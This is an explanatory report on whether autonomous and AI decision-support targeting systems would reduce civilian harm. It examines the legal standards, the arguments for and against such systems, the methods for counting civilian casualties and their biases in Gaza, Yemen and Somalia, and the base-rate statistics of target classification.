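# How to measure whether an autonomous targeting system would reduce civilian harm

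## What is claimed for autonomous targeting, and what would the claim mean?

Autonomous targeting is the use of software to do some or all of the work of choosing what a military force attacks. Navies have used a simple form of it for decades. The American Phalanx gun, for example, searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires without waiting for a sailor. Newer systems recognise vehicles, buildings and people using machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples. Supporters say that such software can tell fighters from civilians better than soldiers do, and so would save civilian lives. Opponents doubt that it can, and fear that it would lead to many more attacks even if it could. The United States is meanwhile planning a military command for autonomous warfare. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026)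 reports that the deadlines came two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines it in nearly the same way, though the White House ordered a review of that directive in 2026. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets, but a person approves the strike.

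The same hardware can operate with or without a human decision to fire. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, cite the Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, in which an operator orders each shot, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires at the targets it has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes armed drones from the American company Anduril that can fly a whole mission alone but, according to the firm's chief executive in 2023, still wait for an operator's decision before attacking. A drone may also start a flight under human control and finish it without that control if it loses its radio link. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats this "last mile" separately from intelligence processing and target nomination, and argues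 for judging particular systems instead of AI as a whole. This is sound advice, because a finding about one mode of one system may not apply to another.

### How a target becomes a strike

Armed forces divide targeting into different steps, but Blanchard and Bruun, two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condense several published doctrines into a four-phase cycle. Commanders set the goals of the campaign. Staff identify and list targets and choose the means of attack. Forces then locate and attack the target. Finally, analysts assess what the attack achieved, and their findings inform the next cycle. Soldiers also speak of the "kill chain", whose steps are find, fix (determine the target's position), track, target, engage and assess. An engagement is one use of force against a target, whatever its result.

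Militaries can use decision-support software at nearly every point in the targeting process. If an army suspects a man of belonging to an armed group, a program may compare his daily movements with those of other suspects and flag him as a possible target while staff draw up the target list. Another program may help forecast how many civilians an attack on his house would kill. Once an officer has approved him as a target, a tracking tool may alert the operators when his phone reaches a certain address, as Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly does. After the strike, other software may help assess the damage. At least in principle, a person can halt the process at each of these points.

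An autonomous weapon system plays a role only once the attack is under way. Its users rely on a target profile, a description that its sensors can match, such as the radar signature of a tank, and they may limit where and for how long it operates. The weapon then fires at whatever matches that profile. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021) points out that the users will not necessarily know the exact target, place, time or circumstances of the resulting attack. People still judge what counts as a target, but they do so earlier and in general terms.

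### What the law forbids and what it allows

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the rules that matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, and to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. None of these rules forbids an attack merely because the attacker expects it to kill civilians.

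Armed forces use two numbers to help turn proportionality into a procedure. A collateral damage estimate is a forecast, made before a strike, of the civilian harm it will cause. A casualty cut-off is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. If the cut-off is five, a local commander can approve a strike with an estimate of three deaths, but a strike with an estimate of eight needs approval from someone more senior. A strike below the cut-off can still be unlawful, since even three deaths may be excessive for a trivial target. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, warns that heavy reliance on computed figures can displace the judgement that the law requires and make civilian harm seem normal. An estimate that assumes the target has been correctly identified also leaves out the chance that he is a civilian, and counts only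 the expected harm to people nearby.

### The supporters' case

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, written around 2013, the roboticist Ronald Arkin starts from the conditions that lead soldiers to commit war crimes, among them revenge after heavy losses, poor training, unclear orders and pressure for a high body count. Arkin argues that a machine need not feel anger or fear and, above all, need not protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot first because waiting could be fatal, whereas a robot can hold its fire because its commander can accept losing it. Arkin also cites better sensors, faster merging of information from many sources, and freedom from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency under stress to read new information to fit what one already believes. Arkin's example is the American warship Vincennes, whose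 crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The research behind Arkin's claim had produced a prototype, which Arkin's laboratory tested in simulation. Arkin thought machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, "but not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations in wars between states, not in counterinsurgency. Arkin also supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

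The argument from self-protection is strongest when the system is compared with an infantryman. The crew of a remotely piloted drone is also in no danger from the person on the screen, and Arkin concedes that abuses with such drones are well documented. Much of the advantage therefore disappears if the baseline, the rate of civilian harm without the system, comes from drone strikes. Arkin also equates better adherence to the law with saving civilian lives, but the law permits some civilian deaths, so a force that never broke it could still kill many civilians.

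Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, begin from the harm itself. They work at CNA, an American research organisation, and drew on its analysis of several thousand incidents in which military operations had harmed civilians. Having worked out how such harm comes about, they looked for places where AI could interrupt it, and picked out four:

- Software could watch the area around a target and send an alert when someone enters it, since a crew that fixes on the target may miss a passer-by.
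- It could compare the images behind a collateral damage estimate with newer ones and flag a change, such as extra vehicles near a building.
- It could warn that the vehicle under surveillance is no longer the one the crew began to follow.
- It could recognise protected symbols, such as a red cross, that the operators had overlooked.

All four proposals are alerts to people. If they all worked, that would make a good case for decision support that protects civilians, but little case for a weapon that attacks on its own. Lewis and Ilachinski checked their proposals against a drone strike in Kabul and concluded that some might have averted the harm, though the right alert is easier to pick in hindsight. They also note, as supporters of precision tend not to, that an accurate bomb does not protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for fighters.

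David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general of the US Air Force, claims much more in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He expects greater accuracy to permit smaller warheads, or none at all. When he commanded the operation enforcing the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, he ordered the use of inert bombs against air-defence weapons that the Iraqi military had placed near protected sites. He also expects automatic recognition to misidentify fewer targets because it is not affected by fatigue or hunger, and notes that an uncrewed aircraft can circle for longer before anyone has to act. Finally, he argues that the side that completes the kill chain faster should win sooner, or deter the war altogether, and that a shorter war kills fewer civilians.

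The inert bombs are a real case, but they illustrate a commander's choice of weapon. Deptula supports his other claims with reasons but no casualty figures. One of those reasons is poor. He argues that autonomous weapons, by definition, do not have indiscriminate effects because they can select targets, but a weapon can select the wrong targets.

Nathan Wood, who studies military ethics at the Hamburg University of Technology, defends autonomous weapons on legal grounds. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the duty of distinction binds attackers, not their equipment. A bomb cannot tell a civilian from a soldier, yet not every bombing is unlawful. Wood judges an attack by whether the commander uses a weapon where its known weaknesses are acceptable.

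Wood imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with soldiers and usually five to ten civilians inside. Destroying it would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it recognises uniforms well but weapons only fairly well, and confuses mops with rifles and telephone receivers with pistols. Wood argues that both attacks would be proportionate, so the duty to minimise harm requires using the drone. The reasoning is hard to fault on those numbers, but Wood stipulates them and compares the drone only with a bomb. Soldiers who cleared the building room by room might make fewer mistakes than the drone.

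### The doubts

Wood quotes Human Rights Watch's 2016 objection that autonomous weapons would face "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" in telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. Human Rights Watch's briefing *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) deals with decision support instead and raises three concerns. The first is that armies are fielding systems faster than anyone can test them. The second is that the speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks can leave no room for precautions, and a force that creates its own time pressure cannot use that pressure as an excuse. The third is that people tend to defer to the machine's output, so software meant to help their judgement weakens it. Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium until states have safeguards in place, which would put the burden of proof on the armed forces.

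On speed, the briefing cites ASGARD, a prototype targeting system that British forces tested in Estonia in 2025. It was meant to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and to double the army's lethality. Deptula would count the time saved as a gain. Part of that disagreement is factual, since it depends on whether that time was previously spent waiting or checking.

In *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, a paper for the disarmament group Article 36, Dawes (2022) disputes Arkin's premise. Dawes argues that most civilian harm in war comes from accumulated collateral damage, mistakes and the gradual acceptance of both, rather than from soldiers who lose control of their emotions. If that is right, a machine without emotions would remove only a small part of the problem. It would also let its users operate over wider areas and for longer, creating more opportunities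 for accidents. Dawes gives no figures for how much harm each cause accounts for, though the point about wider and longer use does not depend on them. The point about mistakes could also support autonomous targeting, since better recognition ought to reduce mistaken identity.

### Three claims that people run together

The claim that AI targeting would spare civilians may mean any of three things. The classification claim is that the system tells fighters from civilians better than a person does. The per-strike claim is that each strike harms fewer civilians. The campaign claim is that a whole campaign harms fewer civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski argue mostly for the per-strike claim, while Deptula argues for all three. Wood's drone would make the per-strike claim true even if it classified people worse than any soldier, because the alternative to using the drone was a bomb.

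The classification claim can just as easily be true while the campaign claim is false. Suppose that analysts working by hand identify 100 people a month as fighters, and 10 of them are false positives, meaning civilians wrongly classified as targets. Software identifies 1,000 people a month, of whom 50 are false positives, so the share of mistakes falls from 10% to 5%. Suppose also that the army strikes everyone on either list, and that each strike kills the person aimed at and, on average, one civilian bystander. The analysts' list then leads to 110 civilian deaths a month, or 1.1 per strike. The software's list leads to 1,050, or 1.05 per strike, which is slightly fewer per strike but nearly ten times as many in total.

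One reply draws on Deptula's argument about shorter wars. If victory takes 1,000 strikes whoever picks the targets, the analysts need ten months and their strikes kill 1,100 civilians, 50 more than the software's. On the same figures, whether the campaign claim is true depends on whether faster targeting brings forward strikes that would have happened anyway or adds strikes that would not, and no accuracy test can settle that. Better classification doesn't guarantee that the per-strike claim is true either. If trust in the software led commanders to approve attacks on crowded homes, and the average rose to two bystanders per strike, the extra deaths would far exceed those avoided by putting fewer civilians on the target list.

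### What the field evidence is about

Most field evidence concerns decision-support systems, but armies have also used autonomous weapons. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, calls them a battlefield reality in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Just Security cites the V2U, a Russian drone that reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets with no operator, and the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya, whose manufacturer disputes that it acted autonomously. These accounts describe what the weapons could do but include no count of the civilians they harmed. Wood notes that the great majority of autonomous weapons now in service or under development attack equipment, such as missiles, tanks and ships. A weapon's success against incoming missiles is weak evidence of how well it would distinguish civilians from fighters.

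It is uncertain how much of the decision-support evidence would carry over to full autonomy, and Blanchard and Bruun give the main reason. A false positive in decision support harms nobody until a person accepts it and acts on it, but in an autonomous weapon it leads directly to an attack unless something intervenes. Civilian deaths under decision support therefore reflect both the software and its reviewers. Removing the reviewers might increase deaths sharply if they had been catching mistakes, or make little difference if they had been approving everything.

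Timing also differs, in a way that could favor the autonomous weapon. A target list may be days old when the aircraft arrives, whereas an autonomous weapon takes its readings at the moment of attack and, with the right design, might hold fire because a bus has pulled up. But its users must set the target profile in advance and cannot foresee every scene it will meet. The largest difference is probably volume. Under decision support, a person has to approve each strike, which limits the number of strikes. Autonomous weapons remove that limit, so evidence from decision support is weakest on the campaign claim. It is a better guide to technical failure, because AI in either role depends on good data and tends to fail in conditions it wasn't designed for.

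## How are civilian casualties counted, and how far off are the counts?

The per-strike claim and the campaign claim both depend on a count of dead civilians, and complete counts seldom exist during a war. Watchdog groups record individual incidents from news and social media. Statisticians compare separate lists of names to estimate how many deaths are missing from all of them. Survey teams ask families who has died, and armed forces assess their own strikes. All of these methods miss some deaths. A method's detection rate is the share of civilian deaths it finds.

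The best recent evidence comes from Gaza, Yemen and Somalia. It covers attacks that people approved, sometimes after software suggested the target, rather than attacks by autonomous weapon systems. None of the counts lists the strikes that software helped to choose separately.

### Recording one incident at a time

Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm from air and artillery strikes, keeps some of the most widely used records. Its researchers read local-language news and social media every day, archive what they find, and group all reports of an event at one place and time into a single incident. They then locate the incident as closely as photographs and satellite images allow, and grade the evidence by the rules in Airwars' *Methodology*. The table gives the grades with figures, as of 6 December 2025, from Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, which covers American operations there since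 2007.

| Grade | Meaning | Incidents | Civilian deaths reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | The attacker accepts responsibility, or two or more credible sources report the harm and the attacker was probably active nearby | 37 | 91–167 |
| Weak | Only one source reports the harm | 25 | 89–98 |
| Contested | Sources disagree about who attacked | 23 | 53–122 |
| Discounted | The dead were fighters, or someone else was probably responsible | 14 | 11–20 |

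The total depends heavily on which incidents one counts. The top row gives 91 to 167 deaths, and adding the weak and contested incidents raises the range to 233 to 387.

Airwars gives each death toll as a range that reflects disagreement between sources. Suppose a local newspaper first reports five civilians killed and later ten, while a doctor at the hospital reports seven. Airwars takes each source's latest figure and records 7 to 10. If another source says the dead were fighters, the minimums for civilians and fighters are both zero, under the rules in Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023) on Gaza. At least seven people died in the attack, but it adds nothing to either minimum, so a campaign total built from minimums can be much too low. The range also excludes people buried under rubble until a source reports them dead.

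The grades mean slightly different things in different wars. Local reports in Gaza rarely name the attacker because people assume it is Israel, so Airwars grades a credible incident there as "fair" even if only one source names the attacker.

Recorders can only find deaths that somebody reported. A family killed on a remote farm with no phone signal may go unrecorded, and more deaths go unreported when journalists flee or the internet goes down. A recorder's own rules can also exclude deaths. AOAV (Action on Armed Violence), another recording group, works from English-language news and leaves out reports that describe the dead only as "several" or "numerous". Still, incident records have a great advantage over the statistical methods for judging a weapon, because they tie deaths to a particular place, date and attack.

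### Estimating the deaths that nobody recorded

Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, estimates the unrecorded deaths from the overlap between lists. Suppose a hospital lists 600 dead, volunteers collecting obituaries list 500, and 300 names appear on both lists. The hospital therefore recorded 300 of the volunteers' 500 names, or 60%. If it recorded the same share of everyone who died, its 600 names are 60% of the total, and 1,000 people died:

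600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000

The two lists together hold 800 different names, which leaves 200 deaths that neither found.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a person on one list is no more and no less likely than anyone else to be on the other. Suppose both lists come from a city, and another 500 people died in villages that neither the hospital nor the volunteers reached. The estimate would still be 1,000, but the true total would be 1,500. Copying names from one list to the other also lowers the estimate. If the volunteers had added another 100 names from the hospital's list, they would have 600 names and an overlap of 400, and the formula would give 900.

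Lists can also overlap too little, since families may not bother to report a death that the hospital has already registered. If 1,000 people died and the lists shared only 200 names instead of 300, the estimate would be 1,500. Missing 50 of the 300 matches because of spelling differences would raise the estimate from 1,000 to 1,200. These problems are common. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* acknowledges that two of its lists drew on social media and that all of them may have covered smaller towns poorly.

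A third list helps because analysts can then test whether two of the lists overlap more than they would by chance. With three lists, the recorded dead fall into seven groups, according to which lists they are on. Analysts fit models to those groups to predict the size of an eighth, the dead who are on no list, but they cannot use any model to identify a village that all three lists missed.

*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) applied the three-list method to the war in Gaza from 7 October 2023 to 30 June 2024. The lists were hospital lists from Gaza's Ministry of Health, an online survey by the same ministry, and obituaries from social media. The study estimated 64,260 deaths from injury, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance error) of 55,298 to 78,525, by averaging models that made different assumptions about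 how the lists depended on one another. By that estimate, the ministry had missed 41% of the deaths.

Michael Spagat, an economist at Royal Holloway who studies war deaths, thought this was good evidence that the ministry's count was too low. But he told reporters that the result was "a lot more uncertain" than the paper suggested, according to NZ Herald. Two of the three lists came from the ministry, and the plausible models' confidence intervals together spanned 47,457 to 88,332 deaths.

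### Asking families

*Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, also led by Spagat, that did not use the ministry's lists. Between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025, interviewers visited 2,000 households, ten in each of 200 places spread across tent camps, shelters and ordinary housing. One adult per household listed everyone who had lived in the household on the day before the war and said what had happened to them. Restricting the list to household members prevented relatives in different households from reporting the same death. Only 58 of the 2,058 households approached refused to take part.

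The respondents listed 9,729 people, of whom 393, or 4.0%, had died violently. The same share of Gaza's 2.23 million people would be about 90,000 deaths. Because the sample did not match the population exactly, the researchers gave extra weight to under-represented groups, based on age, sex, home district, household size and type of dwelling. That lowered the estimate to 75,200 deaths, or 3.4% of the population, with a range of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure for the same period was about 49,090, which gives a detection rate for violent deaths of about 65%, or 57% to 77% across the survey's range.

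The true number may well be higher than 75,200. The interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, where between 449,000 and 494,000 people remained. They interviewed people who had fled those areas, and the researchers assumed a similar death rate among those who stayed, although staying near the fighting was presumably more dangerous. Nobody could report on a household in which everyone had died. The researchers also left an estimated 12,200 missing people out of the death toll. Respondents may have inflated the estimate by listing some relatives who lived elsewhere, but the average household in the sample was smaller than in the population, which suggests that they mostly did not.

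The two studies use very different methods and cover different periods, but both imply that the ministry missed between a third and two-fifths of the deaths. This agreement is more persuasive than either study's exact total. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* cites three studies that found no systematic over-reporting by the ministry, which critics had accused of inflating the toll. Daily Sabah's *Study puts Gaza death toll over 75,000, challenges inflation claims* reports that a senior Israeli officer told Israeli media in January 2026 that the ministry's figures were broadly accurate, though the army said this did not reflect its official data.

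Neither study is much help in evaluating a targeting system, because both include fighters and mix deaths from air strikes with deaths from shelling and gunfire. A survey repeated over time could show that fewer people were dying in a war, but it would need much more detailed questions to show which weapon or way of choosing targets was responsible.

A survey can, however, find deaths that strike records leave out. Spagat and colleagues estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths, 8,540 more than they would have expected without the war. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis, in *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas*, distinguish the direct effects of an explosion from indirect ones, such as the loss of healthcare, water and electricity. If a bomb hits an empty power station, for example, incident records may show no casualties even if patients later die because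 their hospital lost power.

### How an armed force assesses its own strikes

The United States is one of very few countries whose armed forces publish an account of the civilians they have killed. The Pentagon's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (Department of War, 2026) explains the procedure. A report of harm may come from troops, journalists, charities or social media. Staff check that it gives a date, time, specific place and some reason to think American forces were involved, and they try to fill any gaps. They then search for a US operation that fits, and the case can end there if they find none. If they find one, a unit that took no part in it reviews the evidence and decides whether it is "more likely than not" that the operation killed or injured a civilian. The commander may accept the finding, send it back or order a fuller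 investigation.

"More likely than not" is an undemanding standard, but many allegations are rejected before anyone applies it. In Responsible Statecraft (2022), Airwars described 70 assessments by the American-led Coalition in Iraq and Syria. Only seven went past an initial checklist, on which a single "no" made the allegation "non-credible". In at least 18 cases, the Coalition reached that verdict before Airwars had responded. The Pentagon issued new instructions in 2023, so this may not describe current practice.

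Civilian deaths are harder to count from the air. Drone footage shows a roof before a strike and rubble afterwards, and the rubble looks much the same whether or not anyone was inside. A crew that saw nobody go in has little reason to look for bodies, so the oversight that led to the deaths also makes them harder to detect. Some of the wounded die days later, after the aircraft has left. Airwars reports that Larry Lewis, one of the two CNA researchers who proposed AI alerts for drone crews, had earlier studied American drone strikes in Pakistan and found that operators sometimes could not assess the damage, especially when they relied mainly on aerial surveillance. Britain acknowledged one civilian death from its air strikes in Iraq and Syria. According to The Conversation, its defence ministry said that its figures for enemy dead were only estimates because it could not visit strike sites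 inside Syria, and the same difficulty applies to civilians. Investigators on the ground can search ruins and question neighbours, as reporters did in Iraq. An autonomous weapon that has lost its radio link may not send back any footage of the damage.

### The same strikes in two counts

In the spring of 2025, American forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. The Department of War accepts that three of its attacks killed 153 civilians and injured 243. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) puts the toll at at least 224, in at least 30 incidents. *Pentagon Admits To Committing Major Civilian Massacres in Yemen Last Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the Yemen Data Project, another monitoring group, counts at least 238 deaths.

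Where the Department and Airwars have both assessed an attack, their figures are close. For a strike on a house in Sanaa, the Department accepts five deaths and Airwars initially found three or four. For the attack on the port of Ras Isa, the Department accepts 80 and Airwars counts at least 84. The official table lists 68 killed and 47 injured at a detention centre in Saada. The accompanying text swaps those two numbers, but only the table's version brings the deaths from the three attacks to the total of 153.

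Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from the other 27 incidents. If Airwars' figure for Saada is close to the official one, those incidents account for about 70 deaths, or two or three each. Measured against Airwars' records, the Department has acknowledged 10% of the incidents but 68% of the deaths. It has counted the large incidents and has either missed or not yet finished assessing the smaller ones; in February 2026 it was still working on 15 more reports from Yemen. If a new targeting system replaced a few large incidents with many small ones, the official count could therefore fall sharply even if just as many civilians died.

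The two records are also less independent than they look, because Airwars had itself referred all three acknowledged attacks to the US military. The complete overlap may only show that the military looked into incidents Airwars had referred to it. The capture-recapture formula would give 30 × 3 / 3 = 30 incidents, but this would not establish that Airwars had found every one.

In Somalia the US and Airwars counts are much further apart. As of 6 December 2025, US forces had confirmed five civilian deaths since 2007, while Airwars graded 91 to 167 as confirmed or fair. The official figure is between 3% and 5% of Airwars'. Sampson (2026) reports in *Army Times* that American strikes there rose from 10 in 2024 to 124 in 2025, yet the Department's report for 2025 confirms no civilian deaths from that year's strikes in Somalia and lists three allegations as still open. Given the record in Somalia,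 the official count of zero is weak evidence that those strikes were unusually careful or hit places with unusually few civilians.

Annual totals are also an unreliable guide to how careful the forces were. The official count of civilians killed by US operations worldwide rose from two in 2024 (Al-Monitor, 2026) to 153 in 2025. All 153 died in three attacks in one country, during a campaign that had no equivalent the year before.

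### Fighter or civilian?

On 1 April 2018 an American aircraft struck a vehicle near El Buur in central Somalia. US Africa Command announced that the strike had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. As The Intercept recounts, the command admitted a year later that a woman and a child were among the dead. In 2025, after outside groups supplied information, its assessors re-examined the footage and concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage boy.

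Getting an adult man reclassified as a civilian is harder. In August 2018 Africa Command announced another strike that had killed four "terrorists". Amnesty International interviewed seven people and concluded that three of the four were civilians: a businessman and two well-diggers. An internal military file that The Intercept obtained lists the allegation as not credible. According to the file, the assessors considered only two of the four men armed, and relied on unspecified "circumstantial factors" to link three of the four to the armed group al-Shabaab. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until 2017, said that men of military age counted as legitimate targets if they were seen with suspected members in places sympathetic to the group. Africa Command disputed this.

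If Bolduc is right, the official count misses the very mistake that better classification is supposed to prevent, because a man whom the military wrongly takes for a fighter before the strike is still recorded as a fighter afterwards. Airwars makes the opposite assumption and treats the dead as civilians unless a source indicates otherwise, so it probably counts as civilians some fighters whose neighbours kept quiet about them. Both the Department and Airwars exclude people who were taking part in hostilities, so they differ mainly in how they classify people whose status is unknown.

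Uncertainty about who the dead were can be a bigger problem than uncertainty about how many there were. In the Gaza survey, women, children and people over 64 made up 42,200 of the estimated violent deaths, and men aged 18 to 64 made up 32,900. The number of civilians killed would be about 42,000 if all of those men and nobody else were fighters, and about 75,000 if none of the dead were fighters. Neither extreme is plausible, but the difference of about 33,000 between them is larger than the 26,000 deaths that separate the survey's estimate from the ministry's count.

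A count of civilian casualties can depend entirely on who is classified as a civilian. The Department of War reports no civilian casualties from its 2025 operations in Latin America against people it calls "narco-terrorists", which included attacks on boats. It refers readers to its legal manual for the difference between civilians and combatants. If it classifies everyone aboard a boat as a combatant, it would count nobody killed or injured aboard as a civilian casualty.

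### Whose strike was it?

A drone strike outside Mogadishu on 18 March 2024 reportedly killed more than 20 people, including children. Africa Command denied responsibility, and security sources told the *Washington Post* that the drone was Turkish. The think tank New America, which keeps its own tally of American strikes, thought the case exposed a weakness in Airwars' figures. According to Airwars, US strikes in Somalia may have risen from 20 in 2022 to 47 in 2023. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024) points out that most of this increase came from alleged strikes, which rose from 7 to 32, while strikes the US had declared rose only from 13 to 15. In at least 13 of the alleged strikes, no source directly implicated the United States. Airwars had inferred an American role because Somali officials mentioned "international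 partners", who could equally have been Turkish.

Airwars' director, Emily Tripp, replied that the group includes a wide range of possible cases so that it can ask Africa Command whether it was involved. That is reasonable for a watchdog, particularly since the US has a history of passing off its covert strikes as someone else's. But it makes the combined total a poor measure of a trend, because strikes by a new foreign air force can make American operations look more frequent or more deadly. Airwars added a category for unknown international forces in August 2024.

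Even a detailed report can leave it unclear how many civilians died and who killed them. According to an Airwars incident file, al-Shabaab's news agency reported in November 2025 that American and Somali forces had attacked the town of Jamame with air strikes and artillery, killing 12 civilians, eight of them children. Al-Shabaab is a party to the war, and even if all 12 deaths are real, American aircraft may have caused all, some or none of them. A study of AI targeting would also have to establish which of the American strikes had used the software, and no outside recorder can see that.

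### When the detection rate changes

Undercounting does not by itself ruin a comparison. Suppose a method finds 60% of civilian deaths both before and after an army adopts a new targeting system. If the recorded deaths fall from 600 to 300, the true number has fallen from 1,000 to 500, and the army can fairly say that deaths have halved. The danger is a detection rate that moves:

recorded deaths = actual deaths × detection rate

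If 1,000 civilians die in each of two years, but the share of deaths recorded drops from 60% to 30%, recorded deaths fall from 600 to 300 even though the actual number of deaths is unchanged.

The share of civilian deaths that gets counted can fall for many reasons just as an army changes its methods. The fighting may move from a city where many people have phones to the countryside. A government may cut the staff who investigate civilian harm, as the Pentagon has done. AI-assisted targeting could itself lower the share, because if software lets an army carry out ten times as many strikes with the same number of assessors, they have a tenth as much time for each strike. The share counted can also rise, so a safer weapon may look worse than the one it replaced if reporters have only just started to pay attention to the war.

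Casualty counts for recent years also tend to rise later. In its report on 2025, the Department of War added eight civilian deaths from a January 2018 raid in Iraq and the death of the teenager killed near El Buur that April. Last year's figure is therefore not directly comparable with the figure for 2018, which has had years to be revised upward.

Even when a count is unusually well checked, as the ministry's is in Gaza, a fall in recorded deaths can hide a rise in actual deaths. The survey puts the ministry's detection rate between 57% and 77%. If recorded deaths fell by a fifth, from 1,000 to 800, after an army introduced a new system, but the detection rate fell from 77% to 57%, actual deaths would have risen from about 1,300 to about 1,400. A fall of nine-tenths would still show an improvement despite an error of that size, but not despite an error as large as the difference between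 the official records for Yemen and Somalia.

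## Which number should fall?

Even an army that could count every dead civilian correctly would have to decide which figure to compare before and after it adopted a new targeting system. That choice can reverse the conclusion about whether the system reduces civilian harm. Most of the examples below are about decision-support systems, but the arithmetic is the same for an autonomous weapon system.

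### Who ends up on the list

A system that sorts people into fighters and civilians produces four kinds of result. It can flag a fighter (a true positive) or miss one (a false negative), and it can leave a civilian alone (a true negative) or flag one (a false positive). Three rates describe how well it does:

- Sensitivity is the share of fighters that the system flags.
- Specificity is the share of civilians that it leaves alone.
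- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really are fighters.

Suppose that software watches 10,000 people in a town, 200 of whom are fighters, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Those sound like good scores, and they give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Civilians | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

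Of the 670 people flagged, 490 (73%) are civilians, so the positive predictive value is 27%. The town has 49 civilians for every fighter, so 5% of the civilians is more people than 90% of the fighters. Overall accuracy would be misleading here, because the system classifies 94.9% of the people it watches correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 98% correctly.

Statisticians call the share of fighters among the people watched the base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on software that predicts which defendants will commit violence after release, works out how far a low base rate limits any such tool. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the share of innocent people flagged. In the town that is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. Multiplying it by the ratio of fighters to civilians gives the ratio of fighters to civilians on the list:

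18 × 200 / 9,800 = 0.37

The likelihood ratio would have to be 49 for half of the flagged people to be fighters, or 99 if the base rate were 1% instead of 2%. For nine in ten flagged people in the original town to be fighters, it would have to be 441. If the software still found 90% of the fighters, it could then flag only about 20 of the 9,800 civilians, a specificity of 99.8%.

The same software would do far better at a trench line. If 900 of the 1,000 people there are fighters, it flags 810 fighters and 5 civilians, and the positive predictive value is above 99%. An army therefore cannot measure that value at the front and assume it will hold in a city. Tanks are also easier for an autonomous weapon to identify than gunmen in a market, because few civilian vehicles resemble a tank.

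SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), screened the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan to look for terrorists. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reports that leaked slides gave a false positive rate of 0.008% in certain cases, but that some tests had an error rate of 0.18%. Applied to 55 million people, those rates would mislabel about 4,400 and 99,000. Both totals are projections and don't show how many people were attacked. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that the data scientist Patrick Ball strongly criticised the NSA's method, while Martin Robbins of *The Guardian* disputed the press accounts of the programme.

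SKYNET apparently flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who often travelled to conflict areas to report. His case suggests that false positives are not randomly distributed among civilians. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) distinguishes the conduct that makes someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, from proxies that tend to accompany it. Media reports about Israel's Lavender system mention proxies such as changing phones every few months or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, both of which a journalist may well do.

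Claims about error rates also need careful reading. In statistics, the false positive rate is the share of civilians that a system flags, but Wolf often uses similar words for the share of flagged people who are civilians. In the town example, the first is 5% and the second is 73%.

### Where to set the threshold

Most such systems give each person a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the system flags a target. A higher threshold flags fewer civilians but misses more fighters. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes this trade-off for classifiers in general. Wolf gives an example in which a person who shows every proxy has a 99% chance of being a fighter, but only half of all fighters show every proxy. A commander who requires every proxy will get a list with about one civilian in every hundred names, and will miss half the fighters. Accepting people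 who show 90% of the proxies adds both fighters and civilians to the list.

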